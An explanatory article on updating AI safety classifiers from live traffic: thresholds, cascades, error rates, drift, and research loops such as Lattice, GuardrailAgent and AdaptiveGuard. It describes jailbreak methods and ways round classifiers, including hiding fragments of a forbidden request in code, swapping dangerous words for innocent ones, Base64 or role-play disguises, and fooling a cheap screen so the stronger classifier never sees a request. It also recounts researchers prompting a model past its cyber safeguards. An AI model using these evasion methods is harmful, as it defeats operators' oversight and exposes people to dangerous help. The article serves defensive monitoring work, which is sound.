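# Continuously updating safety classifiers from live traffic with little human labelling

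## What does a safety classifier do, and why does it go out of date?

A safety classifier, which engineers also call a guardrail, is a machine-learning model that judges whether what people ask an AI system, or what the system answers, is harmful. Companies run it alongside the main AI model, which writes the answers, and let it block exchanges. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, though far smaller than the models they protect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions sizes of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

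The classifier is usually one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a main model trained to refuse, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that an AI model gives help it was trained to refuse. When a jailbreak works on the main model, the classifier may still catch it.

The hard part of running a safety classifier is keeping it up to date. A company trains the classifier on the examples it has, then runs it on production traffic, the real requests and answers that pass through a deployed system. Over time, users start asking for different things, attackers find new wordings, and the company may change what it allows. People can repair the classifier each time, but a single threat can take them days or weeks. Some researchers and companies are therefore trying to build systems that find the classifier's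 failures in production traffic, learn from them and release a repaired version with little human labelling.

### Requests, answers and whole exchanges

A request classifier checks the user's message before the main model replies, and an answer classifier checks what the main model writes. Using both still leaves a gap, because neither checks the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attacks that exploit this gap. An attacker can scatter fragments of a forbidden question through a computer program and have the main model join them, so that the request looks like ordinary code. Or the attacker can tell the model to replace dangerous words with innocent ones, so that an answer about chemical reagents reads like one about food flavourings.

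An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes such substitutions easier to spot. It first checks the request alone, then keeps scoring the answer as the main model produces it, and can stop the answer midway. In Anthropic's tests, it cost about 50% more to run than the request and answer classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

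### From score to decision

A classifier outputs a score, for example a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the item is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Engineers often decide how many refusals they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

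Developers can also choose to block harmless requests out of caution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer borderline harmful ones get through. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which reduces but does not eliminate the harm of blocking a request by mistake.

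Many systems use more than one threshold. In a cascade, a cheap screen reads all the traffic and passes suspicious items to a costlier classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the screen wastes some computing time but refuses nobody, so engineers can afford to make the screen jumpy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the average cost per item as

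cost of the screen + *f* × cost of the costlier classifier,

where *f* is the fraction of harmless items that the screen passes on. They leave harmful items out of the sum, on the assumption that these make up a negligible part of real traffic. In one of the cascades in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the screen cost about a third as much as the classifier behind it and passed on about 10% of traffic. That gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. A later version used a linear probe as its screen: a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity and costs almost nothing. It passed on about 5.5% of production traffic.

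Saving compute this way makes the system less secure. If an attacker can get the lightweight screen to classify a request as harmless with high confidence, the request never reaches the stronger classifier. How vulnerable a cascade is depends partly on what its screen checks for. Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI has used a screen that checks only whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

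### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. The counts are invented, but their ratio is of a plausible order of magnitude.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that get through, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks, here 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 900 of 1,899, or 47%. More than half of the classifier's blocks are therefore wrong, even though it blocks only one harmless exchange in a thousand,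 because there are so many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. With a false-block rate of 1%, about eleven of every twelve blocks would hit a harmless exchange.

Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score from 0 to 100: 100 × 2PR / (P + R). The classifier in the table scores 62. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the same classifier would wrongly block about one harmless item, miss 100 harmful ones, and score 95. The score is higher only because harmful items make up a larger share of the test set. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in production.

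F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier errs mainly by blocking harmless items or by missing harmful ones. Ming and colleagues tested the classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, had in production in March 2026 on requests framed as role-play. It had an F1 score of 84 even though it blocked 67% of the harmless items. The score was this high because the classifier also caught 97% of the harmful items, and the reported rates imply that the test set had about twice as many harmful items as harmless ones.

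Volume is the other reason why false-block rates have to be tiny. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million harmless exchanges a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them. That rate is realistic, since the system with the linear probe refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on production traffic that ended on January 1, 2026. The paper counts refusals as a share of all queries, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure for harmless queries alone, but harmful queries are so rare that the two denominators barely differ. An earlier generation of the system refused 0.38%, which would be 38,000 a day on the same traffic. An update that catches a new attack but raises the false-block rate from 0.05% to 0.1% would add another 5,000 wrong refusals a day, most of them to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

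### Why the classifier is a separate model

A company could train the main model to do this screening itself. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* lists the drawbacks: side effects on the model's other abilities, less freedom to patch it, and more complication in an already complicated training process. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) adds that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier is cheap enough to retrain much more often, and its developers can replace it without changing the model that customers use.

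Keeping the classifier separate from the main model also lets a company offer the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use behind strong classifiers and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. A linear probe is less independent of the main model because it reads that particular model's internal activity, so engineers would normally have to refit it when the model changes.

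### New form, new content, new policy

A classifier that nobody updates gets worse because its traffic drifts, or changes over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the miss rate of a fixed detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months. Harmless traffic also drifts, because people ask for different things as they get used to what AI systems can do. A classifier can therefore start to block legitimate users even if attackers have learned nothing new.

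Some failures happen when someone asks for help with a known kind of harm in a form the classifier has not seen. A classifier may recognise a plain question about how to break into a neighbour's house but miss the same question when it is written in classical Chinese or as a burglar's line in a play. Ming and colleagues list both disguises, along with requests rewritten in mathematical symbols, among the techniques that Sangfor met in production.

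New content, by contrast, uses ordinary wording, but the classifier never learned that this kind of request was harmful. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that notices requests for help with gambling getting past its guardrail. These requests don't look like attacks, so a detector that searches for strange wording has little to detect. Sangfor's March 2026 classifier missed 57% of the harmful items in a test set of gambling requests. On the role-play set, it missed under 3% of the harmful items but blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. An outdated classifier can therefore let too much through or block too much, and the fix has to address whichever error it is making.

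A change of policy differs from both because the correct label for a request can change even when the request stays the same. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower rule in August, under which users should get far more help with tasks such as interpreting lab results. In the company's own tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Part of the drop came from rewritten rules and part from a classifier that had become better at fine distinctions, but the announcement gives no breakdown.

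The correct label for a request can change even if nobody rewrites the rule. In its published description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to block the discovery of software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. It treats the discovery of those that other tools can already find as low-risk, so a competitor's new release can move a request from the blocked category to the low-risk one. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the severity of jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw back then would have given an attacker something new, but the same behaviour would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

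A policy change breaks an assumption that much of the work on automatic updating depends on. Piet and colleagues allow the mixture of requests and the proportion of harmful ones to change over time, but they assume that "the label of a given sample will not change". That is a reasonable simplification for jailbreaks over ten months, but a new policy can change the label of the same request. Gathering more traffic does not help by itself, because the stored examples still carry the old labels. A person or an automated system has to relabel them, including the ones in the test set.

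One response is to include the current policy in the classifier's input, so that a rule change needs no retraining. Older designs can adapt little in this way. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an operator of Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, can switch off one of its 14 fixed categories but must retrain it for any structural change. Adding new rules to the input is not enough either. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that classifiers often learn to link surface patterns to fixed labels and may keep doing so when the rules change. It proposes training on the same item under several versions of a policy and relabelling it for each version, so that an item may change from unsafe to safe when the policy gains an exemption. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tested image classifiers on 2,000 cases under 28 policy variants, also found existing ones brittle when the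 policy changed. All three papers propose a replacement for the designs they criticise, and two of them cover only images, so they are stronger evidence of the problem than of a solution for text.

### Repair by hand

The usual remedy is a cycle of manual work. Someone discovers that harmful items are getting through. Analysts decide whether the failure is real, how serious it is and how far it extends. Annotators collect and label fresh examples, engineers retrain the classifier on them, and the company tests and releases the new version. At Sangfor this took a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. Developers of the largest models plan for the same routine. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it expected people to find new jailbreaks, and that it would then generate artificial examples similar to those it discovered and train a new classifier on them.

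Fable 5 went through the cycle unusually publicly in June 2026. Outside researchers at Amazon discovered a way of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. For triage, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so it concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. It still trained a new classifier. Government researchers tested the new safeguards, and access resumed on July 1.

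Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not the variants an attacker might try next. The company also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The August repair of the biology classifier aimed instead to reduce blocks, and took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and professional dual-use requests. Much of the work was deciding which requests the classifier should block, which staff could not have learned from production traffic.

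## What would a closed loop have to do?

Ming and colleagues call it "an open problem" to build a system that keeps discovering new threats in production, learns from them and defends against them with little human effort. Such a system is usually called a closed loop, because the repaired classifier goes back into production, where the search for failures starts again. A round is one pass through the loop, from discovering a failure to releasing an update.

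Discovering, learning and defending involve at least nine steps, and a system can automate some of them while people still do the rest.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Production traffic, complaints, outside reports | A suspected failure, with examples | A detector, a customer or a researcher |
| Confirm | The suspected failure | A description of the threat and its limits, or a dismissal | Usually a person |
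| Obtain labels | Examples and the current policy | A verdict on each example | Annotators or a judge model |
| Build training data | Labelled examples | A larger set, including near-boundary harmless examples | A generating model, with checks |
| Update | Training data and the current version | A candidate version | An engineer or a fixed recipe |
| Test | Both versions and a frozen test set | Error rates for each category | A script, on tests that people chose |
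| Release | Test results | The candidate in production, or a rejection | A release gate |
| Watch | New traffic, blocks, complaints | Signs that the update works or does damage | Alarm limits and staff |
| Reverse | Signs of damage | The old version back in production | An alarm limit or staff |

A judge model is a second, usually stronger model that labels or checks examples in place of a person. Near-boundary harmless examples resemble harmful ones in topic or style, and training on them teaches the classifier to tell the two apart. For example, a question about how to quit gambling resembles one about how to win. A frozen test set is a fixed set of examples that engineers keep out of training and use to compare versions. A release gate is the set of conditions a new version must meet before it replaces the old one.

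Confirming a threat is hard to automate. A sudden cluster of odd requests may come from an attack, or from a school exam that thousands of pupils are taking that week. Whoever confirms a threat also has to define what counts as harmful. Sangfor's description of its gambling threat, for instance, covers betting advice but excludes discussion of gambling as a social problem. The labels, training data and tests all depend on that definition, so if it is wrong, a classifier can pass every test and still block the wrong people. In Sangfor's system, people confirm each threat and take over the few that the loop fails to fix, while nearly all the steps in between are automated.

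If the first step fails, none of the others happen. AdaptiveGuard, a research system that Ming and colleagues compared with their own, learns only when a detector flags an input as unlike its training data, so harmful requests in ordinary words may never trigger a round of learning.

Undoing a bad update takes preparation. Suppose a bad batch of examples enters the training data in round four, and somebody discovers it after round six. Restoring the classifier from round three removes the damage, but also the defences added in rounds five and six. To remove only the bad batch, the operator needs a record of which examples were added in each round, and enough time to retrain without that batch.

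### Five measures

The time that matters to an operator runs from the first harmful use to the moment a defence is in place:

exposure = time to notice + time to confirm + time to build and test + time to release.

Sangfor reports 16 to 24 hours per threat, but it counts from when staff take up the threat for confirmation, so the figure excludes any time the threat went unnoticed. If, for example, attackers use a gap 200 times a day, nobody notices for 20 days, and people then take seven days to repair it, 5,400 harmful requests get through. A loop that repairs the gap in one day would lower the total to 4,200. Noticing the gap after five days, and still taking seven to repair it by hand, would lower it to 2,400.

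The count of human hours per threat should include work that finds no threat. If analysts spend half an hour on each alarm and one alarm in twenty is a real threat, they spend ten hours on alarms for every threat they confirm. The count should also include the threats that the loop passes back to people.

A third measure is the share of threats that the system finds without outside help. Outside researchers found the Fable 5 bypass of June 2026, so it would lower the share for Anthropic's monitoring. The share is hard to calculate because the total includes threats that nobody has found. An operator can estimate it by having its own testers add unfamiliar attacks to the traffic and counting how many the system reports.

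The remaining two measures cover the damage an update does. One is the number of extra harmless requests it blocks each day, which the operator can measure by running the old and new versions on the same production traffic. The other is regressions, which are cases or categories that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. An average can hide a regression. If a classifier covers twenty kinds of harm and its recall on one of them falls from 95% to 55%, its average recall falls by only two points.

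A system can do well on some of these measures at the expense of others. For example, one that blocks everything unfamiliar would have a very short response time but a very high false-block rate.

### OpenAI's pipeline of 2022

Companies were feeding production traffic back into classifiers well before the present systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The main difficulty was that harmful items are rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so an annotator reading 10,000 random prompts would expect to find one or two hateful threats.

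OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the examples that people label. Each round began with a large random sample of production traffic, with personal information masked. The classifier scored every item, and the pipeline then selected items in three ways. It drew some at random to keep part of the data representative, some from those that scored above a threshold because these were probably harmful, and some from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. A final weighting step kept the most common kinds of traffic from dominating the selection.

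An experiment compared this active learning strategy with random sampling. Both began with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources and ran for three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 production items, and each strategy picked about 2,000 of them for labelling. About 40% of the items picked by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or roughly 40 examples against two over the three rounds. The classifier also improved more with active learning in every category.

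Training on production data greatly improved classifier quality. Markov and colleagues scored classifiers on production traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A model trained on public and artificial examples scored 0.09 on self-harm, and adding 60,000 labelled production items raised that to 0.62.

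People did the labelling, and much of the effort went into checking their work. For each category, OpenAI's auditors reviewed ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had rated probably harmful. Simple agreement between annotators and auditors is a poor measure when harm is rare, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would still agree with the auditor nearly every time. OpenAI also split the training data in half from time to time, trained a classifier on each half, and flagged items in the other half where the classifier's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of an audited sample of the flagged items had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all of them. Before each release, staff also searched by hand for failures in the new version, a method that OpenAI concedes does not scale. They found, for example, that the classifier gave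 high hate scores to harmless sentences containing the word "black", such as one about disliking black cats.

Two of the pipeline's three selections relied on the classifier's own scores, so a harmful item that the classifier labelled harmless with high confidence could reach an annotator only through the random draw.

By 2026 people were doing much less of the labelling. OpenAI's annotators had judged every item the pipeline selected. At Sangfor, staff confirm a threat from at least 30 examples, and models then write and label about 4,000 training items. This approach would probably have failed in 2022. When Markov and colleagues added machine-written examples amounting to twice their labelled data, and labelled each one according to the prompt that produced it, the classifier got worse. Smaller, curated sets of artificial examples did help. Newer systems use stronger models to write the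 examples and check them before training.

The threats have also changed. OpenAI's paper is mostly about finding rare harmful content in ordinary traffic, while the 2026 systems also have to deal with people who disguise their requests to get past the classifier.

### What a loop can change

A round can end in retraining the classifier, moving the threshold, rewriting the rules that a model reads, or adding entries to a memory of past attacks. These changes differ in how fast an operator can make them, how easily it can undo them, and how much traffic they affect.

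| What changes | Speed | How to undo it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Almost immediate | Restore the old number | All traffic that the score covers |
| Written rules | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old text | Whatever the model recognises as falling under a rule |
| Memory of past attacks | Almost immediate for each entry | Delete the entry | Items that resemble a stored one |
| Weights | Hours, plus testing | Restore the old version | Unseen variants, but also unrelated categories |

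Lowering the threshold helps when the classifier already scores the new attack somewhat higher than ordinary conversation. If both get the same low scores, no threshold will separate them, and a lower one only blocks more harmless requests.

A written rule can cover a new kind of harm without any training examples, if the model applying it can recognize the harm from the description. But the model has to process the rules each time it classifies an item, which takes more computing power than running a small trained classifier. It can also miss that a rule applies when the content is cleverly disguised.

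A memory-based system compares each new request with stored attacks and blocks it if the match is close enough. An operator can delete a mistaken entry without changing anything else. Ming and colleagues object that such a system can store only attacks it has already received, and that it recognises variants poorly.

Retraining changes the weights, the numbers inside the model, so it can teach the model a pattern that applies to new requests. This also makes retraining risky, because an update aimed at gambling can change verdicts on medicine. Restoring an old version undoes such a mistake quickly, but it also removes everything else the model learned from the update.

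*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options for Uber's customer-facing assistants. Stored examples needed constant upkeep and worked poorly on unfamiliar requests. A trained classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but needed retraining when an assistant's permitted tasks changed. Uber chose a language model that reads written rules, with a median response time of 95 milliseconds. The case for written rules was stronger at Uber than it would be for a single product, because one model had to serve many assistants with different rules.

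An operator can also combine the options. It might add a rule or a memory entry on the day it confirms an attack, and remove it once a retrained classifier handles the whole family of attacks.

### Lattice: a loop that rewrites rules

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Distyl AI that updates only written rules, not the model's weights, although Ming and colleagues list it among methods that retrain the guardrail. Each rule is a prompt that tells a language model what to look for and what to ignore. The system flags a conversation if any rule applies. A single small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, writes the rules, applies them, and plays both the users and the attackers in simulated conversations.

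Lattice first builds a set of rules from 100 labelled conversations in ProsocialDialog, a public collection of 58,000 dialogues with safety labels. The model simulates a short conversation based on each example, applies the rules and compares the result with the label. If the rules miss something harmful, the model broadens a rule or writes a new one. If they flag something harmless, it narrows the rule responsible. It also deletes rules that never apply and merges similar ones. The system keeps a new set of rules only if F1 does not fall.

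On the training conversations, Lattice's F1 score rose from 82 with 23 rules to 93 with six. The final rules scored 91 on 652 held-out conversations, but the paper gives no starting score for those, so the gain on new data is unknown. On the same 652 conversations, Llama Guard scored 66 and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, running on the same OpenAI model as Lattice, scored 87. Lattice had the advantage of learning from conversations in the same collection. Building the rules cost about $20 and took 46 minutes.

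Half of the held-out set was harmful, which inflates the score. Lattice wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless conversations. At that error rate, if 0.1% of conversations were harmful, fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct. ProsocialDialog is full of ethically awkward conversations, so the error rate on everyday traffic might be much lower, but the paper includes no test of this.

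After deployment, Lattice runs something like a closed loop. The system checks each new conversation against its own rules and against one general safety rule. If only the general rule applies, it treats the conversation as a gap in its coverage. The model then acts as an attacker and searches for variations that evade the rules, and the system revises the rules in response.

Broadhurst and colleagues tried this on 100 conversations about ethics, after building the rules on social situations. The system found eight gaps, generated 24 test cases and made five updates, and F1 rose from 86 to 93. The scores come from the same 100 conversations in which the system found the gaps, and with so few conversations, the gain may come from about ten verdicts.

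A deeper problem is that the rule for accepting an update depends on F1, which cannot be calculated without labels. The system compares F1 before and after the change and restores the old rules if the score has dropped. The written procedure calculates F1 on the deployment conversations, which the paper calls unlabelled. ProsocialDialog could supply the labels in the experiment, but in live use either people would have to label conversations or a model would have to judge its own rules. The result therefore does not show that the loop can run without supervision.

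The general rule also limits what Lattice can discover. If an attack gets past both the general rule and the specific ones, the system records no gap. The eight gaps it found were conversations the general rule had flagged.

### GuardrailAgent: a loop that builds a memory

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores attacks instead of rewriting rules. The system, from the German research centre CISPA, keeps three collections: about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 papers about jailbreak techniques, and about 900 answers that models gave after successful jailbreaks. It first compares each request with the stored prompts. If none matches closely, a language model checks whether the request follows one of the summarised techniques. If the request passes both checks, the main model answers it, and the system compares that answer with the stored answers.

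The memory grows in two ways. The system searches the web for new jailbreak datasets and papers on a schedule that the operator sets. It also saves a request as a candidate for the prompt collection when the request passes the input check but the output check catches the answer.

In tests on ChatGLM3-6B, an older model chosen for its weak built-in protection, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. Much of this result reflects attacks already described in GuardrailAgent's memory, which held summaries of the papers behind at least four of the ten attack types tested, as well as many jailbreaks from online forums.

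The technique summaries help the system catch jailbreaks that don't closely match the stored prompts. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms to make jailbreaks look less like the stored prompts, 232 of 1,440 got past that comparison, but the rest of the input check caught 184 of them. The rewriting targeted only the stored prompts, so an attacker who also worked around the summaries might do better.

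GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless test prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One of the blocked prompts asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It matched a stored "jailbreak" that, judging by the published extract, was an ordinary request for a travel plan. The system had imported that entry from a public jailbreak collection without anyone checking it. Deleting the entry would be easy, but someone would first have to find it among thousands of others.

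The system is also slow and expensive for a classifier. The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for an outside model, and costs about $0.006. Ten million requests a day would cost about $60,000.

To test learning from misses alone, Chang and colleagues started with an empty memory and added only what the output check caught. After about 90 jailbreaks, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0%. The method worked best on attacks built from a fixed template, where a few stored examples cover almost all the rest. It was much weaker against PAIR and TAP, two methods in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its request until the attack succeeds.

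The output check also has to catch a miss before the system can learn from it. The researchers ran the full system, with its memory already filled, on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from the main model. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught 15.9% of those misses. Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, about 137 would pass the input check and about 22 of those would become candidates for the memory. The answers to the other 115 would reach the user, and nothing would be added to the memory.

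## How can a system find attacks that its classifier missed?

When a classifier misses an attack, the logs mark the exchange as harmless, just like ordinary traffic, so nothing about the verdict gives an analyst a reason to open it. The main model never answers blocked requests, so the operator also doesn't learn whether the model would have refused them anyway, or whether the user only wanted help with homework.

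### One-sided feedback

Learning theorists study a version of this problem under the name apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner that finds out whether it was right only when it accepts an item. Someone sorting apples can taste one to find out if it is rotten, but learns nothing about the apples they throw away. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that spam filters have the same problem, because users often don't check removed mail, so a filter gets no correction when it removes a good message.

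If staff review only what a safety classifier blocks, they will find the items it blocked wrongly but never the attacks it missed.

A simple example shows how many mistakes a learner can make when it gets the correct label only for items it flags. Suppose that exactly one wording out of a very large number is harmful, and that users keep sending it. A learner that got the correct label after every decision would miss it once and flag it from then on. A learner that gets labels only for flagged items can't detect the miss unless it flags some items that look harmless. Say it flags each harmless-looking item with probability *p*. Over *T* items, it raises about *pT* false alarms and misses the harmful wording about 1/*p* times before flagging it. The total, *pT* + 1/*p*, is smallest when *p* = 1/√*T*, where it equals 2√*T*. For a million items, the learner should flag one in a thousand, which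 leads to up to about 2,000 mistakes.

No other method does much better. Raman and colleagues prove that, over *T* items, the best possible learner makes between √*T*/8 and 1 + 2√*T* mistakes on average in the worst case, or between 125 and 2,001 for a million items. With full feedback, it can make at most one. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable method that works without random choices, though its bound on mistakes is slightly higher.

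Unlike this imaginary learner, an operator can send an item to a reviewer without blocking it, so a false alarm takes up staff time and no user is wrongly refused. But the theory is too optimistic in assuming that every check reveals the truth, since reviewers make mistakes. Attackers also change their wording, while the harmful wording in the example stays the same.

Blocked requests are harder to check, because an operator can't let dangerous ones through to see what happens. The operator could run the main model on a sample of them and withhold the answers, which would at least show how often the model refuses.

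### Why random checks find so little

The simplest search is to read a random sample of the exchanges that the classifier let through. If one in a million is a missed harm, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about three million. At a minute per exchange, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. One example is also rarely enough to repair a classifier. Sangfor's loop starts from at least 30, and collecting those at random would mean reading about 30 million exchanges. Yet a failure this rare is not negligible. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, it happens ten times a day.

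A judge model can read far more exchanges than people can, but at that volume its false alarms become the problem. If it wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, a search of three million exchanges will turn up 3,000 false alarms and about three attacks that the classifier missed.

Random checks work for common failures. If the classifier misses harm in one exchange in a thousand, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how often the classifier fails, which no targeted search can do by itself.

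To find rare misses, a system has to pick out a small part of the traffic in which misses are more common. A useful measure of how well it does so is

concentration = share of misses it flags ÷ share of all traffic it flags.

A method that flags half of the misses and 1% of all traffic has a concentration of 50. Reviewers would have the same chance of finding a miss in about 60,000 flagged exchanges as in three million random ones.

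### Flagging unusual requests

One approach is to look for inputs unlike the classifier's training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that missed attacks will be among them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AdaptiveGuard*, working with Transurban, a toll-road company that was developing a customer-service assistant. They had noticed that a fixed classifier missed many disguised attacks. Llama Guard caught 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 of the same prompts when they were encoded in Base64.

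AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier of 137 million parameters. It represents each prompt as a point in a space with many dimensions, using the activity in its second-to-last layer. The harmless training prompts form one cloud of points and the harmful ones another. For a new prompt at point *f*, the system measures the distance to the centre *μ* of each cloud:

*d* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)].

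The matrix Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction, so a difference adds less to the distance in directions where training prompts vary a lot. In the best-performing version, the system treats a prompt as new if its distance to the nearer centre exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

Yang and colleagues tested this trigger on 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten attack types, and on 954 ordinary prompts, some harmless and some plainly harmful. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These rates imply that it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The 96.8% precision is high because jailbreaks made up about half of the test set. The trigger flagged jailbreaks at about 27 times the rate of ordinary prompts, a concentration of 27. If one production request in a million were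 such a jailbreak, reviewers would therefore have to read about 37,000 flagged requests to find one.

The trigger may also do worse on attacks from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues had trained the detector to separate 17,176 other jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, and some of those jailbreaks may have resembled the test attacks. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic, its detector flagged nothing for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. For each of the other four, it flagged between 20% and 60% of a batch that mixed harmful and harmless examples. One of those four was gambling, so this kind of detector can flag some requests with new content. Ming and colleagues were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own rival system, but they helped it by letting it learn from the whole batch instead of only the part it had flagged.

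Once the trigger fires, AdaptiveGuard updates itself on the flagged prompt. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each update took 0.6 seconds. Across the ten attacks, the classifier needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, and 38 for the slowest attack.

In a further test, a single classifier learned the ten attacks in sequence, from roughly 50 prompts each. After learning each attack, it caught all 50 held-out prompts of that attack. When training on an attack stopped as soon as detection reached 95%, it caught 98% on average, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for an attack called Zulu. Yang and colleagues conclude that the classifier remembered the earlier attacks, but they describe testing it only on the attack it had just learned. This test would not show whether the classifier had forgotten the first attack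 by the time it learned the tenth.

The experiments don't test updates on false alarms, which would probably cause the most trouble in production. Every update used a jailbreak that the trigger had correctly flagged. In live traffic, the trigger would flag far more unusual but harmless prompts than jailbreaks, and the method has no step for telling them apart. A classifier trained to treat all flagged prompts as attacks would soon block unusual but legitimate requests.

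Yang and colleagues restarted the classifier for each attack and checked for damage on the ordinary prompts. F1 stayed at about 85. But two thirds of those prompts were harmful, so if F1 was computed with harmful prompts as the positive class, a classifier that blocked everything would score 80.

### Distance to the nearest examples

Comparing a request with two centres can hide a gap in the training data. A topic may lie close to the middle of all harmless traffic even though the training set contains nothing like it. Sangfor's system therefore compares each conversation with its closest neighbours. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, processes the conversation *x* and every training example. The novelty score is the average distance to the ten nearest examples *x*₁ to *x*₁₀:

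*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ)].

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Suppose five of a request's ten nearest examples have a cosine of 0.6 with it and the other five have a cosine of 0.5. The request's score is (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. A request whose ten nearest examples all have a cosine of 0.9 with it scores 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would keep the first request for further analysis and ignore the second.

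Sangfor sets the threshold automatically by scoring each training example against all the others and taking the 99th percentile of the scores. If production traffic looked just like the training data, 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 100,000 out of ten million conversations a day. The system then groups similar conversations above the threshold into clusters and passes a cluster to staff only if it has at least 30 members. If the clusters averaged 200 members, staff would review at most 500 a day.

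Because a cluster needs 30 examples, a threat that appears ten times a day takes at least three days to form one. A lone attacker's attempts may never form one if the attacker varies the subject.

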